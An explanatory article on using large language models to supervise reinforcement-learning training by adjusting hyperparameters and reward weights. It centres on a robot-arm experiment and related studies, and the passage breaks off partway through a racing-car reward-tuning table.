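# Language models as supervisors that retune reinforcement-learning controllers

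## A language model above a reinforcement-learning controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores better. Engineers use the method to build controllers for robot arms, vehicles and game characters. Such a controller turns numerical measurements into numerical commands and produces no language. Its training depends on settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as how large a correction to make after each batch of attempts, or how heavily to penalise a crash. People usually choose these settings from experience and restart training if a run goes badly.

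Some researchers now give part of that job to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model reads measurements of the controller as the controller learns or works, and changes a few of the controller's settings. The language model is called the supervisor, and the reinforcement-learning system is called the controller, or agent.

### A robot arm that learns to reach

In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) tested such a supervisor on a simulated robot arm, a task simple enough to serve as a running example. The arm has two links, moves in a plane, and must touch a target without hitting a round obstacle. Each attempt, or episode, starts with the arm, target and obstacle in new random positions and ends when the arm reaches the target, when it collides, or after 120 time steps.

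At each step the controller receives a state, which describes its situation. For this arm, the state is fourteen numbers covering the joint angles, the target, the obstacle and its radius, the tip of the arm, and the gap between the arm and the obstacle. The controller responds with an action, here a speed for each of the two joints. It then receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The reward combines credit for getting closer to the target, a bonus for arriving safely, a penalty for a collision, and fixed penalties for moving and for passing too near the obstacle.

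The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an undated tutorial, describes the aim of learning as finding a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. In practice the policy is a neural network, and its weights, thousands of adjustable numbers, determine what it does in each state. The arm's network outputs an average speed for each joint, and during training the controller draws the actual speed at random from a bell curve around that average. Without this randomness, the arm would never try new movements.

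Late rewards make training harder because the bonus comes at the last step, while the turn that made it possible may have come sixty steps earlier. PPO, the algorithm that trains this arm, therefore also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of a state, which is the return the controller can expect from there on. If the critic estimates a position's value at 4 and the arm goes on to collect 6, the movement it made there has an advantage of 2, meaning it did better than expected by that amount. Training makes movements with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

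PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, limits how much more probable. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take each recorded action and divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Call that ratio r and the advantage A. The algorithm then maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more probable than before, pushing it further brings no extra credit. (The limit is soft, since clipping removes the incentive for a bigger move without forbidding it.) Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2. With no limit at all the average was −0.39, dragged down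 by one task on which training ended far below random.

The system therefore has two kinds of numbers, weights and settings. The weights are what the controller has learned, and PPO updates them after every batch of experience. The settings include the value of ε, the size of each correction and the penalty for a collision, and PPO uses them without ever changing them. Settings of the learning process itself are also called hyperparameters.

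### What the supervisor changes and what it leaves alone

A supervisor in the strict sense reads telemetry (measurements of the controller's learning and behaviour) and changes settings that its designers have exposed to it. It doesn't choose actions or write weights itself. If it halves the size of PPO's corrections, the arm's controller will end up with different weights, but PPO still computes them from what happened to the arm.

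This gives two loops. In the inner loop, the controller acts, collects reward and updates its policy. In the outer loop, the supervisor reads telemetry, makes a change or does nothing, and waits. The outer loop is much slower. Rao and Advani trained the arm for a million time steps, and the supervisor made 24 decisions in each run, or about one per 40,000 steps, which is at least 340 attempts at the target. The outer loop is slower partly because language models are slow, and partly because a changed setting shows its effect only after the controller has gathered new experience under it.

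A controller may need different settings at different points in a run. In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) measured how performance depends on hyperparameters at several points during training, for PPO and two other algorithms, and found that this relationship changes strongly as training goes on. One reason, given in the survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), is that the agent generates its own training data. An arm that has learned to avoid the obstacle produces different experience from one that keeps hitting it, and may need different settings.

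Although the best settings change during training, adjusting them along the way may not help much. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks and tested one of the simplest mid-run adjustments, steadily lowering the learning rate to zero. This helped on four of the five tasks, but the gains were very small except on one, where scores rose by 15%.

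### Four kinds of setting

The learning rate scales every correction to the weights. A higher rate makes the arm learn faster until the corrections overshoot and performance oscillates, while a lower rate makes progress steady but slow. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a PPO study in urban air mobility, the reward oscillated at a rate of 10⁻⁴, training at 10⁻⁶ was stable but took far longer, and 10⁻⁵ gave the best balance. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) reports the same trade-off for the policy network, where a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ brought quick early gains and then instability.

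Andrychowicz and colleagues call a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a safe default. That is three times the rate that made training oscillate in the air-mobility study and thirty times the rate that worked best there. A supervisor that relied on remembered defaults would set a poor rate on one task or the other, so it needs telemetry from the current run.

The limit on policy change, ε, is also a learning setting. A higher value lets each batch of experience change the policy more. PPO seems fairly tolerant of different values. In tests by Schulman and colleagues, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Andrychowicz and colleagues advise starting at 0.25, though 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some of their tasks. They also warn that settings such as learning rate and batch size can interact strongly, so varying one while holding the other fixed may give misleading results. A supervisor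 that adjusts one setting at a time has the same problem.

The entropy coefficient is the usual setting for controlling exploration. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and the coefficient sets how much the training objective rewards randomness. A higher coefficient widens the bell curve from which the policy draws the arm's joint speeds, so the arm tries more varied movements and hits the obstacle more often. A lower coefficient narrows the curve, so the arm repeats what has worked so far, even if that is a mediocre route it found early.

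The effect of the entropy coefficient varies from task to task. In *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control*, a coefficient of 0.01 trained more stably than larger ones and beat the baseline. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no significant help from entropy bonuses on four of their five tasks. They suspect that PPO's own limit on policy changes and a careful choice of starting weights had made the bonuses unnecessary. On such tasks, a supervisor would gain little by adjusting the coefficient.

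Reward weights set how much each goal or penalty counts in the total reward. Rao and Advani's reference recipe for the arm has a collision penalty of 5, a bonus of 5 for safe arrival and a multiplier of 3 on progress. Raising the collision penalty keeps the arm farther from the obstacle, but if the penalty is high enough, the arm may stop short of targets close to the obstacle. Lowering it lets the arm pass closer to the obstacle. A larger multiplier on progress favours faster movement. The learning rate affects how the controller reaches a good policy, but a reward weight also changes which policy is best. Changing a weight also changes the scale of the total reward, so a supervisor cannot use that total to compare performance before and after the change. It needs a fixed measure, such as the share of attempts that end in safe arrival.

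Operating settings apply while the controller is running, when its weights may be frozen. They include targets (where the arm should reach, how much clearance it should keep), limits (a cap on joint speed or motor force) and the choice of trained controller. A higher speed cap makes reaches quicker but collisions harder, while under a lower one the arm may run out of time. Choosing a controller means switching between options rather than adjusting a value, as when the supervisor replaces a fast policy with a cautious one. A change to any of these settings takes effect immediately, with no learning period to limit the effect of a mistake. A policy trained under one speed cap may also face situations under another that it never encountered.

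### Arrangements that look similar

Language models have several other roles in reinforcement learning, sometimes under the same name. In the simplest case, the model reads the arm's state and sets the joint speeds itself, so there is no separate controller to supervise. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, consider language models unsuitable for fast, low-level control because they respond too slowly and lack a grounded representation of the physical world.

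GuidedSAC comes closer. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, and they do use the word "supervisor". Two language models share the job. An advisor looks at a replay of the latest attempt, including images, and decides whether help is needed. If so, a coder writes a small rule-based program, and for the rest of the episode the program's output is added to the controller's own action at each step. The controller, which runs the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, then learns from the corrected attempts.

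Ma and colleagues prove that learning still converges on the best policy if the corrected behaviour is at least as good as the controller's own in every state. They find this condition reasonable because the advisor can always decline to intervene, but that holds only if the advisor can identify when intervening would make things worse. On four toy tasks, GuidedSAC earned the highest reward of the methods compared. But the generated program replaced the controller's action entirely in these tasks, and on two of them the program was optimal from the start, so those two results mostly show that a language model can solve a simple grid puzzle.

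In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) override the actions of three simulated firefighting aeroplanes that learn through multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) with PPO. A small language model turns instructions into a target location for each aeroplane and steers the aeroplane until it gets there. They left 200 time steps between interventions; shorter pauses made the behaviour unstable. Guided teams learned better than unguided ones, and the gain was larger when the instructions followed a fixed rule, "go to the closest fire", than when another language model composed a strategy.

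Siedler and Gemp's override does not itself change reward functions or policy weights, as they stress, but the overridden steps enter the training data as ordinary experience, and PPO updates the weights from them. Ma and colleagues avoided algorithms in PPO's family because these typically leave out the steps at which someone else intervened, so they learn little directly from the guidance. Both groups had to deal with actions that the controller did not choose. A supervisor in the strict sense does not create this problem, because the controller chooses every action in the data.

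Picking among trained skills is harder to separate from supervision, because the choice of controller is one of the listed operating settings. Hösch and colleagues built a two-against-two video game in which teams fight to hold a zone. They trained four policies with PPO: navigate, combat, secure and retreat. About every half second, a language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns one of these policies to each player on its team. The assigned policy acts 12.5 times a second, or about six times per assignment.

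The team won 67.0% of 1,000 games against a single policy that had learned the whole game at once, and lost 19.2%. Against a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of if-then rules, it won 46.4% and lost 51.5%. Hösch and colleagues describe that result as statistically equivalent (p = 0.103), which is generous, because the test only failed to establish a difference and the behaviour tree was still five points ahead. Against human pairs, the language model won 25.6% of its games and the behaviour tree won 13.3%.

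This differs from supervision in the evidence the language model uses. The model reads the state of the game (health, distances, time left) and decides what each player should do next, so it works as the top layer of the policy. A supervisor would look at how well each skill had been performing and replace a skill when its results got worse. Hösch and colleagues say that one possible reason the language model did not beat the if-then rules is that it was not aware of how the skills were executing.

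In Eureka and Text2Reward, both from 2023, the language model writes the reward function as code before training starts. Eureka also revises the code between runs based on the results. A supervisor instead adjusts the weights in an existing reward function during a training run.

### A case on the border

Adaptive virtual model control is a harder test of the definition. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on a simulated seven-joint arm in *Never Too Rigid to Reach*. In virtual model control, an older technique, software calculates the forces that springs and dampers would exert if they connected points on the arm to the target, then converts those forces into motor commands. Xu and colleagues use a PPO policy to adjust the virtual springs and dampers continuously. From the positions and speeds of three points on the arm, the policy sets a stiffness and a damping value for each point, plus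 two numbers that balance the points against each other.

Those eight numbers were settings in the classical technique, but here they are actions, because the learned PPO policy picks new values based on the current state. The PPO policy is therefore the controller, even though it only tunes another controller.

The language model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the task and feedback from the system and labels behaviour as rigid, unsafe or inefficient, but it does not set the eight numbers. Each label reduces the reward, and the weight on a label can change. For instance, if stiffness is getting in the way, the weight on "rigid" goes up.

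Raising that weight during training is supervision in the strict sense, because the language model changes an exposed setting and leaves the learning to PPO. But when the language model labels a movement as rigid, it supplies part of the reward itself, so it seems fairest to describe it as both a supervisor and a judge of behaviour.

The results do not separate those roles either. After two rounds of guidance, the arm reached its target in 0.150 seconds with a final error of 7.6 centimetres, while a version with hand-tuned springs took 0.429 seconds and had a final error of 8.6 centimetres. But the hand-tuned version also lacked the reinforcement learning and a stability constraint that Xu and colleagues had added, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the language model.

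### Older relatives

Engineers were using slow loops to retune fast ones long before language models existed. In gain scheduling, a table changes a controller's settings with the operating conditions, such as the speed and altitude of an aircraft. The 2017 paper on PPO by Schulman and colleagues includes a small-scale version as an alternative to clipping. It penalizes the distance between the old and new policies and uses a rule to adjust the penalty. The rule halves the penalty if the policy moved less than two-thirds of the intended distance and doubles it if the policy moved more than one and a half times that distance. The best variant of this scheme scored 0.74 on the seven robotics tasks, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

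Population-based training, also from 2017, runs many learners in parallel and adapts their hyperparameters during training, replacing weaker learners with altered copies of stronger ones. It needs no theory of why a setting works, only enough computing power to run the whole population. Dynamic algorithm configuration, which a 2022 paper set out in general form, treats the choice of settings as a control problem in which a policy observes the state of a running algorithm and changes its configuration.

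Rao and Advani place their supervisor within that last framework, but they use a ready-made language model where earlier work trained a policy for the purpose. This avoids having to train the tuner or write a separate rule for every combination of symptoms. They concede that when engineers know a failure, its warning sign and its remedy in advance, a hand-written rule is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable.

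## Changing training settings while the agent learns

Rao and Advani built the robot arm's supervisor, the AI Training Manager, to work on a training run that is already under way. Each of its decisions starts with a prompt full of measurements and ends with a change to a few numerical settings.

### One decision from start to finish

Part of the prompt stays the same throughout a run. It gives general advice on reading reinforcement-learning runs, describes the task and what counts as success, and lists the intervention surface, meaning the settings the supervisor may change and how far it may change them. The rest is new each time and includes the current recipe (the value of every setting), recent test results, measurements of how PPO is updating the policy, and the saved checkpoints. The training program first merges these into one clean record so that the supervisor doesn't give extra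 weight to a measurement that appears twice.

The prompt also contains a short history of earlier decisions. For each one, it lists the diagnosis, the change, the result the supervisor expected and the measurements that followed.

The test results come from separate attempts at the target, 80 at each of three difficulty levels, first with the policy's randomness switched off and then with it on. These 480 attempts could take up to 57,600 time steps, while the controller trains for only about 40,000 steps between decisions. This hardly matters in simulation, but on a physical robot, collecting the test results could take longer than the training.

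One language model, GPT-5.4, reads the whole prompt and decides whether to change anything. If so, it names the change, the result it expects and the measurements to check afterwards. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then turns the decision into a command in a fixed format. Rao and Advani write the sequence as three functions, which in plain words are:

assessment = reason( guidance, task, surface, current context )

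command = compile( assessment, surface, format )

change = verify( command, surface, format )

Only the first function receives telemetry from the run. The smaller model therefore has no basis for its own diagnosis, and it is instructed to preserve the decision it receives. Rao and Advani regard the split as a practical convenience and think a sufficiently reliable model could do both jobs.

The verifier, the last function, is ordinary code. It checks the format, checks that the setting is on the surface, and enforces both an absolute range for the setting and a maximum step per decision. As an invented example, the learning rate might be allowed to range from 0.0001 to 0.003 but change by at most a factor of three at a time. A request to go from 0.003 to 0.0005 would be within the range but too large a step, so the supervisor would need two decisions to get there. If a command is invalid,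 the supervisor gets one more try at the format, and after that the training program treats the command as a decision to do nothing.

The verifier cannot check the supervisor's diagnosis, so a permitted change goes through even if the supervisor misread the telemetry.

### Training continues in the meantime

PPO training continues while the language models prepare their answer. The training program sends its request five PPO updates before a change could take effect, for example at update 15 for a change at update 20. The answer is valid for ten updates after the request, and the program discards any answer that arrives later. It applies a valid change between updates, so each update uses a single set of settings.

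This arrangement, called asynchronous, saves time, but the supervisor's decisions are always based on a slightly older version of the controller. Suppose the snapshot in the prompt shows collisions in 80% of attempts, and PPO reduces that to 50% before the supervisor's answer arrives. The program checks the run again before applying the change, but only to confirm that the rules still allow it, so a higher collision penalty chosen because of the 80% rate would still take effect.

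None of the 144 answers in the robot experiment arrived late, so the experiment did not test the rule for stale answers. The rule might apply often with a slower language model or a faster controller.

The alternative is to make training wait. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a general interface through which people, scripts or language models can change a running training job. Requests join a queue, and the training program applies them at control points chosen by its developers. When a language model is in charge, training pauses until it answers, so the training state doesn't change while the model is deciding. The pause leaves hardware idle. Zhang and colleagues list it as a limitation and add that their system cannot yet handle an answer that arrives after training has moved on.

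The five demonstrations train language models and text classifiers, so they do not show how a reinforcement-learning controller would respond to changes in its training settings. In an earlier version, *Interactive Training* (2025), the language-model agent could adjust only the learning rate.

### Doing nothing and going back

The supervisor can always leave the training settings unchanged, and it did so 58 times out of 144 in the robot experiment. This option matters because the program prompts the supervisor for a decision on a schedule, whether or not anything is wrong.

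After a sustained fall in performance, the supervisor may also restore a saved copy of the policy and the internal state of the optimizer (the routine that computes each correction to the weights). It keeps the current training settings, because if the learning rate was far too high when the copy was saved, restoring that rate could make the arm's performance fall again.

Rollback slightly stretches the definition of a supervisor because it replaces the controller's weights, though only with weights that PPO computed earlier. The supervisor used it once in six runs, which is not enough to tell whether it helps.

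### Two bad recipes

To test the supervisor, Rao and Advani took training settings that worked well for the arm and made them worse in two opposite ways. The aggressive version makes large updates to the policy, encourages exploration, and rewards progress strongly while barely penalising collisions. The conservative version makes small updates, discourages exploration, and penalises collisions heavily while giving little reward for progress. They trained each version with and without the supervisor, for a million time steps and with three seeds. The supervisor had the same instructions and could make the same kinds of changes for both versions.

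The final test used 720 new attempts with the policy's randomness switched off, and the supervisor never received the results. The measure is safe success, the share of attempts in which the arm reaches the target without a collision.

| Recipe | Safe success, settings fixed | Safe success, with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.695 ± 0.037 | not reported |
| Aggressive | 0.121 ± 0.019 | 0.764 ± 0.037 |
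| Conservative | 0.413 ± 0.036 | 0.705 ± 0.021 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the three seeds. Both recoveries are far larger than that spread, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Without the supervisor, the arm trained with the aggressive recipe made some early progress, then collided in more than 80% of attempts. With the conservative recipe, it rarely collided but learned slowly and often didn't reach its target. Adding the supervisor cut the aggressive runs' collision rate, averaged over all of training, by 67.5% and more than doubled the conservative runs' average safe success rate.

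The supervised aggressive runs finished 0.069 above the healthy recipe, but each group had only three runs and a standard deviation of 0.037, so the gap could be luck. If it is real, it shows mainly that the healthy recipe was not the best one available. It seems more important that Rao and Advani report no runs combining the healthy recipe with the supervisor. Their results therefore don't show whether the supervisor would improve a reasonable recipe, have no effect on it or make it worse. Most people who might use such a system would start from a reasonable recipe.

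### What the supervisor changed

The values the supervisor reached across the three runs of each kind show that the recovery did not come from correcting the settings.

| Setting | Conservative, at start | Conservative, after changes | Healthy | Aggressive, after changes | Aggressive, at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.000215–0.000935 | 0.0003 | 0.000188–0.000949 | 0.003 |
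| Critic learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001–0.0015 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.001 | 0.00025–0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00141–0.005 | 0.08 |
| Clipping limit ε | 0.10 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.30 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Target KL | 0.01 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05–0.10 | 0.10 |
| Collision penalty | 25 | 25–35 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe-arrival bonus | 2.5 | 3–5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
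| Progress multiplier | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

(Target KL is a second brake on policy change. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the old policy's choices and the new policy's.)

The policy's learning rate moved towards the healthy value whether it started too high or too low, but the collision penalty did not. In the aggressive runs, the penalty rose from 1 to 10, twice the healthy value. In the conservative runs, it started at five times the healthy value, and the supervisor left it there or raised it. One fault in the conservative recipe was too little exploration, yet the supervisor never raised the entropy coefficient above its starting value and in some cases cut it to a quarter of that value. Several other settings ended as bad as they started.

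So Rao and Advani are right that the supervisor did more than restore the healthy recipe. But its changes to the two faulty recipes were less opposed than the faults themselves. In both cases, it raised or kept the collision penalty and lowered or kept the entropy coefficient. It moved in opposite directions mainly on the limits to policy change and on the policy's learning rate, which was ten times too high in one recipe and ten times too low in the other. Correcting the learning rate alone might account for much of the recovery, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because Rao and Advani changed many settings together. They intended the recipes as stress tests, not as a way to isolate the effect of any one setting.

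Rao and Advani attribute the different treatments to the different telemetry, but the prompt also contains the current recipe. The healthy learning rate, 0.0003, is also the value that Andrychowicz and colleagues call a safe default for PPO. A language model with knowledge of this default could identify 0.003 as too high and 0.00003 as too low without using the collision rates. In both sets of runs, the range of learning rates that the supervisor reached includes the default.

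### Did the changes do what the supervisor expected?

The six supervised robot runs produced 144 requests and 86 changes. Before each change, the supervisor recorded a prediction of what would happen and by when. An ordinary script later compared the telemetry with the state of the run before the change to check whether the predicted mechanism had appeared and whether task performance had then developed in a way that supported the prediction.

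The supervisor might, for example, lower the entropy coefficient and predict less random movement, followed by fewer collisions. The prediction counts as fully observed if both happen and partly observed if only one does. Of the 86 predictions, 64 (74.4%) were fully observed, 21 were partly observed and one was not observed.

Rao and Advani present these figures as a description of how often the expected effects matched the telemetry, not as prediction accuracy. A single decision may change several settings at once, and the script checks all their expected effects against the same later stretch of training, so the outcomes are not independent.

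That caution is justified for other reasons too. The first half of an expectation can come true almost automatically, since lowering the reward for randomness usually reduces randomness. The second half is easy to satisfy in a run that is already recovering. Nobody can say how much a particular change contributed without knowing how the run would have continued if the supervisor had done nothing.

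*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) tests proposed changes against an unchanged copy of the controllers during training. The controllers are small teams of simulated agents that must cooperate to collect food on a grid, and language models propose changes to an extra reward that guides their learning. At fixed checkpoints, each proposal gets a short training run from the same saved weights, while one more copy continues unchanged. The language models receive the results and refine their proposals for a second round. Ordinary code then adopts a proposal only if it beat the unchanged copy on the original task reward and the gain was stable. The winning copy, including its weights, becomes the main run.

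Testing proposed changes in short trials guards against plausible but wrong diagnoses, which Rao and Advani's verifier cannot do. It also multiplies the training needed for each decision, and short trials may favour changes that help early over those that help later. Wu and colleagues report better results than with fixed rewards, but picking the best of several trials can produce gains even when the proposals are mediocre. None of their three baselines uses randomly proposed changes, so it is uncertain how much the language models' reasoning contributed.

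### Intervening too often

A changed setting takes time to show its effect, so the collision rate may still be high at the first decision after the supervisor raises the collision penalty. If the supervisor has no record of that change, it may raise the penalty again.

Rao and Advani repeated the aggressive case with the decision history removed from the prompt, so the supervisor received the current telemetry and recipe but not its earlier decisions, its predictions or their results. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, while the standard supervisor averaged 14 interventions in the same case. Without the history, the supervisor repeatedly lowered the entropy coefficient and raised the collision penalty before its earlier changes could have had their effect.

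The single run without the history ended with a safe success of 0.656, compared with an average of 0.764 for the standard supervisor. The gap is nearly three times the standard deviation of the standard runs, which suggests that it isn't just noise, but one run can't show how much results vary between seeds without the history. The behaviour is more convincing than the score because it appeared in all 24 interventions, which is hard to attribute to one unlucky seed.

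Even so, the run did far better than the fixed aggressive recipe's 0.121. Taken at face value, this result means the supervisor achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement without a record of its earlier actions. Having that record seems to have made it more restrained and perhaps somewhat more effective.

How often a supervisor should intervene probably depends on what it changes. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a language model switches the rule for weighting a simulated robot's rewards only once every 100 rounds of training. Another supervisor, which guides exploration, makes a new choice after every episode and did worse when it chose less often.

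### Steering exploration in video games

*LLM-Explorer* (Hao, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to adjust how a controller explores while it learns. On Atari video games, the controllers learn with DQN, an algorithm that usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Normally, every action is equally likely on these random turns. In LLM-Explorer, the language model sets the probabilities instead.

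After each episode, the language model describes how learning is going, based on the total reward and a sample of 100 actions. In a second call, it turns that description into action probabilities for the next episode. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the controller at one point mostly stood still. The language model described it as overly cautious, then raised the probability of moving. For simulated robots, which have continuous actions and learn with a different algorithm, the language model shifts the average of the random noise instead.

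Across 15 games with three seeds each, the mean score relative to human play rose by 37.27% and the median by 13.84%. A few large gains probably explain why the mean rose more than the median. In Freeway, the score rose from 17.75% of the human level to 69.71%.

It's debatable how much of this is supervision. Assuming that the share of random actions shrinks by the same factor at every step, the controller still takes about 37% of its actions at random after 100,000 steps under the settings that Hao and colleagues list. Training on some of the games ended at that point. Choosing the probabilities for so many actions comes close to playing the game, particularly in Freeway, where the solution is mostly to move up.

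An ablation (a test in which researchers remove one part of a system) supports the same conclusion. In Ms. Pac-Man, the controller scored 1.56 alone and 2.75 with the full system. Removing the separate description of how learning was going lowered the score to 2.32. Removing the description of the game, but keeping its name, lowered it to 1.89. The language model's understanding of the task seems to have mattered more in this game than the extra step of analysing the controller's progress.

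Hao and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities after every second episode. Results got worse in all three games tested, with the Ms. Pac-Man result falling from 2.75 to 2.07. This is consistent with the robot-arm run without history, because new exploration probabilities change the controller's behaviour in the next episode, while a new learning rate or reward weight can be judged only after many updates.

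A stronger language model did not help either. GPT-4o scored lower than the smaller GPT-4o mini in all three games. Hao and colleagues speculate that the larger model settles too firmly on particular actions and leaves too little randomness. They also state that every language model they tried improved on plain DQN, but in their results GPT-3.5 scored 1.53 in Ms. Pac-Man, just under plain DQN's 1.56.

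### What the robot experiment leaves open

The robot experiment used large, deliberate faults. Real training runs also go wrong in unplanned ways, such as a gradual loss of skill in one part of the task, and Rao and Advani say their recipes do not represent the range of natural failures.

They also did not compare the supervisor with a hand-written controller or a policy trained to adjust settings. This is a serious gap because the faults they chose look easy to write rules for. A collision rate above 80% is easy to detect, and a few lines of code that cut the learning rate and raised the collision penalty whenever collisions passed some threshold might have rescued the aggressive runs too, without a language model.

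The same question applies to the other experiment with the AI Training Manager, in which a small language model overfitted because it had too few stories to learn from. The supervisor made only 9 changes in 57 requests and cut the final error on unseen stories by 54.3%. Rao and Advani acknowledge that a conventional early-stopping rule could also have limited the damage from overfitting.

The design also limits the supervisor to the settings on its intervention surface. If the arm's state left out the obstacle's position, the arm would keep hitting the obstacle whatever the learning rate or penalty, and the supervisor could only trade collisions against speed. An engineer could add the missing measurement, but the supervisor cannot, because it has no authority over the training code or the network's design.

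Rao and Advani respond to the case for simple rules by arguing that the rules become complicated when problems overlap. For one known fault, an engineer writes one detector and one remedy. When several possible faults produce similar symptoms and call for changes to the same settings, the engineer also needs rules for choosing which remedy to apply. They expect a general reasoner to be most useful in long runs with many objectives and many settings, and give large language models with several training losses and end-to-end driving systems as examples. They call this a hypothesis, and it can't be tested on a robot arm with two joints.

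*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test so far, although it trains language models rather than controllers. Its supervisor is a group of language-model agents. Four watch the run continuously, and three others debate possible changes only when one of the four reports an anomaly, a decline or a standstill. This is a different remedy for over-intervention, since the system doesn't request a decision while training goes well. After the debate, another agent reviews the recommendation and either applies it to the live run or restarts from a checkpoint with the new settings.

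In one experiment, the system kept a coding agent in training for 14.7 days and recovered from 11 failures. Over that time, the share of software tasks the agent solved on its first attempt rose from 52.29% to 65.13%. Any competent supervisor would presumably have achieved some of that rise with two weeks of training. In another experiment, on a smaller model, the system outperformed both a fixed recipe and a general-purpose agent on all nine benchmarks.

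In that second experiment, the agents proposed 131 changes and deployed 20, all of which refined the existing recipe. Three other proposals would have redesigned the learning rule itself, but none of them reached the training run.

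## Changing what the agent is rewarded for

Reward weights help determine which policy is best, so a supervisor that can change them can alter the goal of the arm's controller as well as help it learn.

The reward functions in these experiments are weighted sums, in which each component measures one aspect of behaviour, such as speed or collisions:

reward = w₁ × component₁ + w₂ × component₂ + ...

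### How one weight can reverse the goal

Suppose a controller divides radio capacity among users and could learn either of two policies. Policy A has a throughput (data delivered) of 10 and an outage (lost service) of 2. Policy B has a throughput of 7 and an outage of 0.5. The score is throughput minus w times outage, so A scores 10 − 2w and B scores 7 − 0.5w.

| Weight on outage, w | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
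|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | B |

A still ranks first when w moves from 0.5 to 1.5. A supervisor that alternates w between 1 and 3 reverses the agent's goal with each change, even though either value might be reasonable on its own.

Each change also leaves the critic out of date. Suppose the controller has learned policy B at w = 3, so the critic's estimate of the return is 5.5. The supervisor then lowers w to 1. Policy B now returns 6.5, which is 1 above the estimate, so PPO makes B more probable even though A has become the better policy. A change in the other direction makes both policies look worse than expected. If the controller has learned A at w = 1, the critic's estimate is 8, but at w = 3 policy A returns 4 and policy B returns 5.5.

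New experience gradually corrects the critic. If the supervisor changes w again before that happens, the critic's estimates never match the current reward.

### Extra reward that leaves the best policy alone

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is known as reward shaping. For example, they might give the robot arm a point for every centimetre it moves towards the target. If the arm loses no points for moving away, it can collect points forever by swinging back and forth without reaching it.

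Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. It starts with a potential function, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For the arm, this could be the distance to the target with a minus sign. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

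where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, the arm earns 10 points for moving from 40 centimetres away to 30, and loses the same 10 points if it moves back. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate values cancel, because arriving in a state adds its potential and leaving subtracts it. If the potential at the end counts as zero, all that remains is the starting state's potential with a minus sign. That amount is the same for every policy, so potential-based shaping cannot change which one is best. It can still help, because the arm gets useful feedback long before it first reaches the target.

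Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, this is the only kind of change that is safe without knowing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Ordinary reweighting has no such guarantee. Raising the outage weight from 1 to 3 lowers policy A's score by 4 points and policy B's by only 1. Because the reduction depends on the policy, their ranking can reverse.

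The original proofs assumed that the potential never changes. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning. The cancellation still works if, when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the same value the agent received on arrival. If a supervisor changes the potential in between and the program subtracts the new value, some reward is left over, and the amount can depend on the policy.

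This guarantee also limits what a supervisor can repair. In Rao and Advani's aggressive recipe, the collision penalty was so low that the goal had to change, and potential-based shaping cannot change it.

### A racing car that needed better weights

Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, asked OpenAI's o3 to set the reward weights for a simulated racing car. The goal was to complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. The reward's four components covered speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track.

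The model first guessed the reward weights from a description of the task. PPO then trained the car to convergence, and a script collected statistics from 50 test attempts with each of five seeds. The model received these statistics with all its earlier weights and proposed new ones, five times in total. A human expert went through the same process with the same written information, and neither could watch the car.

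| Round | Success with o3's weights | Success with the expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
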